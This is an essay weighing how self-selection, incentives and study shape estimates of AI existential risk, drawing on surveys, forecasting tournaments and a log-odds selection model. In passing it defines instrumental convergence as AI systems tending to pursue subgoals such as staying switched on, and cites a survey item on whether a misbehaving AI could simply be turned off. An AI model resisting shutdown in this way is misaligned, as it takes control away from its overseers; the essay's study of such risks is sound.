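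A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy* asked why Carlsmith would take shares at all, when concluding that further training was unsafe might cost him a huge sum. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that a cash salary can also create one if staff are afraid of annoying their employer. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider later.

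*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, had already raised this objection, arguing that nearly everyone responsible for raising the alarm at these companies stood to lose a great deal by doing so. A commenter replied that a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Both points can be true, since owning shares would make warnings rarer and each one more informative. An outsider should therefore take a shareholder's warning seriously but read less into a shareholder's silence.

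Companies can also filter their staff. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical danger that only someone who knows three separate facts would recognise. A company could give each fact to a different team and discourage the teams from talking. Anyone who worked out the danger anyway might quit, and the remaining staff would be sincerely unworried. But a commenter on the post noted that employees often believe their company's survival lowers P(doom), for example because a leading company can argue for good policies, so fear of AI can also be a reason to stay.

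Many outsiders suspect the opposite distortion, that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) treated a newspaper article featuring Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as evidence of a public relations campaign. It gave his estimate as at least a 25% chance of a societal catastrophe within five years, a broader category than existential catastrophe.

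The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, counts against the marketing explanation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helps people justify pushing ahead. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but poor evidence of what his colleagues think, because the news covers alarmed employees who resign rather than calm ones who stay.

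Separating the effect of employment from self-selection would require a study that tracks the same people's estimates as their job or pay changes, and searches turned up none. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people argue in public and made no claims about why. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The arguments cover every kind of AI risk the guests discussed, including unemployment, and podcast guests are not a random sample.

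Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. They suggested that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, which would make sense if the wider world is harder on them. Sempere's account also predicts this gap, because the side with more full-time advocates would have more arguments ready.

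## What surveys and forecasting records show about the size of the bias

### How much a filter can move an estimate

People who worry about AI risk are more likely to work on it. The right downward correction to their estimates depends on how strong this selection is and how widely people disagreed before it took place.

The effect of selection is easy to calculate using log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and 5% becomes about −2.9. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of everyone who understands the arguments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the equivalent of 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of these people then give estimates between 1% and 19%. If only the more worried half enter the field, their average log-odds correspond to about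 15%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. If only the most worried tenth enter, the figure is about 42%.

When only the most worried fraction *f* enters, the average log-odds rise by σ × φ(z)/*f*. Here σ is the standard deviation, z is the cut-off that leaves a fraction *f* of a standard bell curve above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. With σ at 1.5, the rise is 1.5 × 0.798, or 1.2, for the most worried half and 1.5 × 1.755, or 2.6, for the most worried tenth. The rise is smaller when people disagree less. If σ were 0.5, the most worried tenth would average only 11%. It is also smaller when selection is only partial. If the more worried half were three times as likely to enter as the rest, the field would average about 9%.

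Studying the evidence could produce the same gap between insiders and outsiders. If outsiders average 5% and several years of careful reading would take anyone to 15%, a survey will find 15% among insiders and 5% among outsiders. It would find the same figures if only the worried half had entered the field. An outsider should ignore the gap if selection caused it, but adopt the insiders' figure if study did. To tell which happened, researchers would have to follow people from before they took up the subject, or get people who hadn't chosen it to study it for a long time.

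### What different groups believe

Estimates reported in the news are a poor starting point for measuring the bias, because nobody knows how many of the quoted researchers' colleagues would have given lower numbers if asked. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

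Surveys at least start from a defined group. Four results appear below. Grace discusses the 2023 result in *FAQ*, and Hadshar reports the two 2022 results, which come from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
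| Authors of AI papers (2,778 in the whole survey) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

Both the questions and the respondents differed. The 2022 question left out futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered, which would lower the answers. The 2026 question didn't mention AI, so it also covered other causes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

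The 59 respondents had all attended a summit on existential risk, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. In the invented population above, the most worried fifth would give a median of roughly 25%. A critic on the EA Forum complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by central figures in the movement, and then polled them. An organiser thought many attendees had filled in the survey before reading the memos, but this doesn't answer the complaint about the invitations.

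Self-selection can produce an even higher figure among people less likely to be experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from the audience at a Harvard event was between 40% and 60% before the event began. The organisers had adapted the question put to AI authors, adding a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", and asked it more than two years later, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But the audience probably hadn't studied AI risk more than the summit's attendees, whose median was half as high, so self-selection probably explains a good part of the audience's figure.

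AI Impacts, the research group that surveyed AI researchers, tried to prevent selection bias. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered payment, and described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. Roughly 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The group asked about extinction in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

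Grace, who led the survey, thinks the best check comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them in, and their median was also 5%. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Neither selection nor study seems to have made much difference within this sample, which counts against the view that either must produce a large gap. It also means that the headline figure largely reflects first impressions.

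About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. In an EA Forum discussion of the survey, one commenter calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20%. The commenter found a threefold difference implausible for such a vague invitation, since response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. A difference of that size would put the true share nearer 30%. Assuming the bell curve, if the more worried half of researchers were three times as likely to reply, a reported median of 5% would correspond to a true median of nearly 3%. So non-response could plausibly have inflated the figure, but much stronger selection would be needed to turn a true 0.1% into 5%.

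AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon".

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and worry among 111 AI experts. Only 21% knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared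 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people are more likely to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that supported the study. The survey also asked about general machine-learning terms, which the most worried participants knew slightly less well. None of its terms came from arguments against worrying. A sceptic could fairly ask for a matching test of those arguments, though if Sempere is right, they have much less standard vocabulary to test.

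The same survey included a small experiment on what causes concern. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to establish an effect. A short excerpt teaches far less than years of study, so the result doesn't rule out learning as the cause, though it suggests that a single good argument rarely changes an expert's mind.

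### Putting worried and sceptical forecasters together

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did more to make each side study the other's case. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

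The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they scored long-range questions by how well each person predicted the other participants' answers. People who did this well tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar thought this might justify giving the lower figures more weight, if people who predict others well also predict the world well. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who talk about forecasting a lot.

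Months of argument did little to bring the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In the comments, one participant blamed slow, written discussion threads and had wanted to arrange calls. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. A third had lost motivation because everything took so long. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

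A follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, dealt with some of these problems. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, held video calls and looked for questions that would settle the disagreement. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant put in 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

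This project comes closest to the experiment needed under Trammell's model, in which people who would normally have stopped listening have to hear the later rounds of argument. By the end, the sceptics could summarise the other side's case well, but their views had hardly changed. That counts against the idea that anyone who studies the arguments will come to share the worry. It doesn't show how large the bias is, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. They recruited the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

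The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of their disagreement about risk was therefore about timing. The sceptics mostly expected the world to change slowly, and their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

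Superforecasters may be self-selected too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that forecasters who came to fear AI might have left to work on safety. This effect is probably small, because selection distorts the small group that people join far more than the large group they leave. If the most worried tenth left the invented population, the average would fall only from 5% to about 4%.

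A stronger reason for caution is that superforecasters earn the title on questions about the next year or two, mostly in politics and economics, where predicting little change is often right. It's unclear whether that habit works well for a technology that might not follow past trends.

### Whose views predicted AI progress

Sempere suggested getting around some of these difficulties by making predictions and seeing which ways of thinking were better at predicting AI progress. He wrote that he could do this even if he had become unable to learn from other people's arguments.

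By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

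Earlier contests run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers also guessed too low at first but improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

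The tournament's experts predicted too little AI progress, and people further from the field were further off. If the field mainly attracted people who overrate AI, its members should have predicted too much. This counts against the sceptics, but only to a limited extent. The four measures all reflect much the same surprise, that language models improved very fast, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

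Sempere's own expectations also look too cautious. In January 2023 he didn't think AGI soon was particularly likely, and he put the chance of advanced power-seeking systems becoming feasible by 2070 at about 40%. By late 2026 people were seriously discussing whether AI would make mathematicians obsolete. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes systems that can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, though it adds that this isn't a self-sustaining acceleration. With 44 years left until 2070, 40% now seems low. If his 10% estimate of doom also refers to 2070, his figures imply a 25% chance of doom given such systems. Keeping that 25% but raising the 40% to 90% would increase his estimate of doom to 22.5%.

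But the larger disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, so being right about capabilities doesn't settle P(doom). In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, compared with 6% for the experts. Without that condition, the same people's medians for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. The ratio between the groups therefore fell only from about nine to six when they assumed AGI. In the 2023 follow-up, both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance by 2100 but still differed more than a hundredfold on existential catastrophe.

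The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of catastrophe, so the record so far doesn't show that good short-run forecasters share a view of the long-run risk. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be better evidence about when AGI arrives than about how dangerous it is.

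Forecasters with good records can also be fairly worried. In October 2024 Samotsvety published estimates of several dangers, partly to guide Sentinel, the risk-monitoring group that Sempere co-founded. Six members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years. They answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which the group combined into about 10%. This happens to match Sempere's 10% for doom, but a million deaths is far short of extinction, and a war that depended on AI could count.

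The spread of the forecasts is more informative than the combined estimate. Although the six forecasters belonged to the same small group, the highest odds were about 66 times the lowest. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of the high estimates. A plain average of the six probabilities would have been 17%.

### Deferring at a discount

A reader who wants to give worried experts partial weight could attribute some of the gap between the safety leaders' median of 25% and the AI authors' median of 5% to selection and the rest to knowledge. If selection explains the whole gap, the reader should stay at 5%, and if it explains none, the reader should move to 25%. If it explains half the gap in log-odds, the answer is about 12%. This calculation generously assumes that the two groups answered equivalent questions and that the AI authors' figure is unbiased.

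The commenter from 80,000 Hours who ended up near 5% by a less formal route argued that if moderate people routinely discount the estimates of worried people, the worried have a reason to state higher ones. For example, if a reader divides everyone's odds by ten, a speaker who honestly says 50% moves the reader to 9%, and would have to say 91% to move them to 50%. Another commenter agreed that this incentive could exist but hadn't seen anyone act on it.

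Applying the same discount to every estimate is a bad rule, even if nobody exaggerates. It would cut the AI authors' 5% to about 0.5%, although their survey had much weaker selection than a summit of safety leaders. It can also correct twice for the same worries. The commenter's 5% already allowed for worries like Sempere's, so discounting it again for them would make it too low.

A different objection in the same discussion was that people may say 5% to mean they can't rule something out, rather than as an estimate. The commenter who raised it asked why anyone would settle on one in 20 rather than one in 1,000. With this much uncertainty, answers should be spread over many orders of magnitude, yet the commenter hardly ever saw 0.1% or 0.001%. The tournament's superforecasters did give such numbers, but they have practice with small probabilities.

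Grace doubts that this explains the AI authors' answers. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers can hardly all be clumsy attempts to express a near-zero probability.

When the tournament's researchers showed members of the public some examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Grace notes that the effect has appeared only once and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. If the effect held for AI researchers, it would be far larger than any correction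 for selection. Admitting only the most worried tenth multiplies the odds by about 14 in the bell-curve example, while the change to the question divided the public's odds by nearly 800,000.
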